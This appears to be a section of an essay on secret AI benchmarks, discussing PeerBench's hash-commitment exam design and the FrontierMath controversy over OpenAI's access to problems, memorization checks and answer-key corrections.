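An organizer can also prove that it fixed a secret test before seeing the results. It computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and publishes only that. Nobody can work out the questions from the hash, but any later change to the file would produce a different one. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, build this into PeerBench, a proposed exam system for AI models with a working prototype:

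1. A contributor writes a test and a scoring program and commits to both with a hash.
2. Every registered model takes the test once, and the contributor keeps the answers.
3. At least three reviewers see random parts of the test and rate its quality from −1 to 2.
4. The test counts toward the models' scores while it is in a pool of current tests.
5. The system then retires the test, publishes it with all answers and reviews, and never uses it for another model.

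Contributors and reviewers put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat. A test's weight in the ranking is

0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation / 100)

or zero if the result is negative. A top-rated test from someone with no reputation gets a weight of 1.4. A test that reviewers rate at 0 still gets 0.6 if its author has a reputation of 200.

Reviewers gain higher standing the more closely their ratings match the consensus, and they can see the other reviews of the same test, so they can do well by copying. This weakens the check on quality. The hash also doesn't show whether a contributor gave the questions to a favored developer beforehand. Wohnig and colleagues expect people to notice if one contributor's scores differ strangely from the others', but they concede that the protection depends on contributors being honest.

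Models also arrive at different times. The fairest comparison would test all models on the same unseen questions on the same day and then discard the questions. That requires a constant supply of good new questions, makes developers wait, and makes models from different rounds hard to compare. Wohnig and colleagues want to offer such rounds eventually, but the prototype scores each model on arrival. A new model may therefore be tested on questions its developer already saw when an earlier model was tested, so its score is provisional until those questions are retired.

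They recommend keeping open benchmarks for practice and using secret exams only to certify results. A neutral body such as NIST could run the exams, funded by fees and public money. The Ladder would be a useful addition because it limits what developers can learn from the scores themselves.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 and kept the problems private to prevent contamination. But Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to both the problems and their solutions.

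Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch got permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, and named OpenAI as a partner, but didn't say that OpenAI owned the problems and could read them. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known about the arrangement, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying.

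The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the funding. In the discussion, Epoch admitted a mistake and cited a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. One reader replied, "Get that agreement in writing." Even a written promise not to train on the problems would still have allowed OpenAI to use them to choose between methods. The ImageNet organizers had raised the same concern about Baidu.

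Epoch promised to disclose funding and access from the start in future. It also prepared about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. For Tier 4, a later set of the hardest problems, it withheld 20 of 48 problems completely. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares how well an OpenAI model did on each part:

| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held them back |
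|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, and on Tier 4 the model did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same pattern. It solved eight problems in two runs, five of them from the withheld part, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

These results are good evidence against large-scale memorization, but they can't rule out a small advantage. With only 53 withheld solutions, a gap must be about 15 percentage points to be distinguished from chance. OpenAI could also read all the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and could have worked out the missing answers itself. The comparison on Tier 4 is cleaner but uses only 20 problems.

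Because of the secrecy, outsiders could also do little about errors in the benchmark, since they could see only a few of the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on June 12, addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The published scores had therefore been too low for a year and a half. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the order of models broadly similar.

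The errors in the answer key also provide a rough test for memorization. A model that had memorized the key would have repeated its wrong answers, so correcting the key would have lowered the model's score. Scores rose instead, which is some further evidence that models were working out the answers.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the new model had saturated Tier 4, scoring 98%. The corrected tier has 43 problems, two of them public, so that score means about one failure. Epoch had withheld 20 problems and later removed seven from the whole tier, so at least 13 withheld problems should have remained. If the arrangement did not change, the model must have solved at least 12 problems whose solutions OpenAI had never received. Because Epoch withheld those problems, memorized answers can't explain the model's success on them.

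### What readers have to take on trust

A secret test replaces trust in every developer with trust in whoever keeps the questions. How good an exchange that is depends on the keeper's interests and on how much outsiders can eventually check:

| Test | What outsiders can inspect | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | Nearly all questions, answers and scores | That no developer trained on the questions |
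| NIST's face recognition tests | Methods and detailed results | NIST's handling of the pictures |
| SEAL | The general method | Scale AI, which also supplies developers with data |
| PeerBench | Each test after it retires | That nobody shared a test beforehand |
| FrontierMath | Twelve problems and the terms of the funding | Epoch's checking, and OpenAI's promise not to train on its problems |

PeerBench's rule of publishing each test after use seems the best of these arrangements because it eventually exposes mistakes and biased questions. It would have revealed FrontierMath's errors much sooner. It is also the most expensive, since every published question needs a replacement and hard questions are already expensive to write. In a podcast, Epoch AI staff discussed benchmarks that cost millions of dollars and last a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking team, thinks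 the expense is worthwhile as long as people want to know what AI can do. He adds that even a benchmark that models solve completely on the day it is released is informative.

Burnham's team has also built FrontierMath's set of open problems, which needs no secret answers because the problems are unsolved. A sponsor can own the questions without having an answer key. The problems must also be interesting and checkable by a program, and Burnham says the main bottleneck is thinking of ones that meet all three conditions. Readers have to trust the checking program instead of the keeper of the answers, but anyone can inspect the program if it is published.
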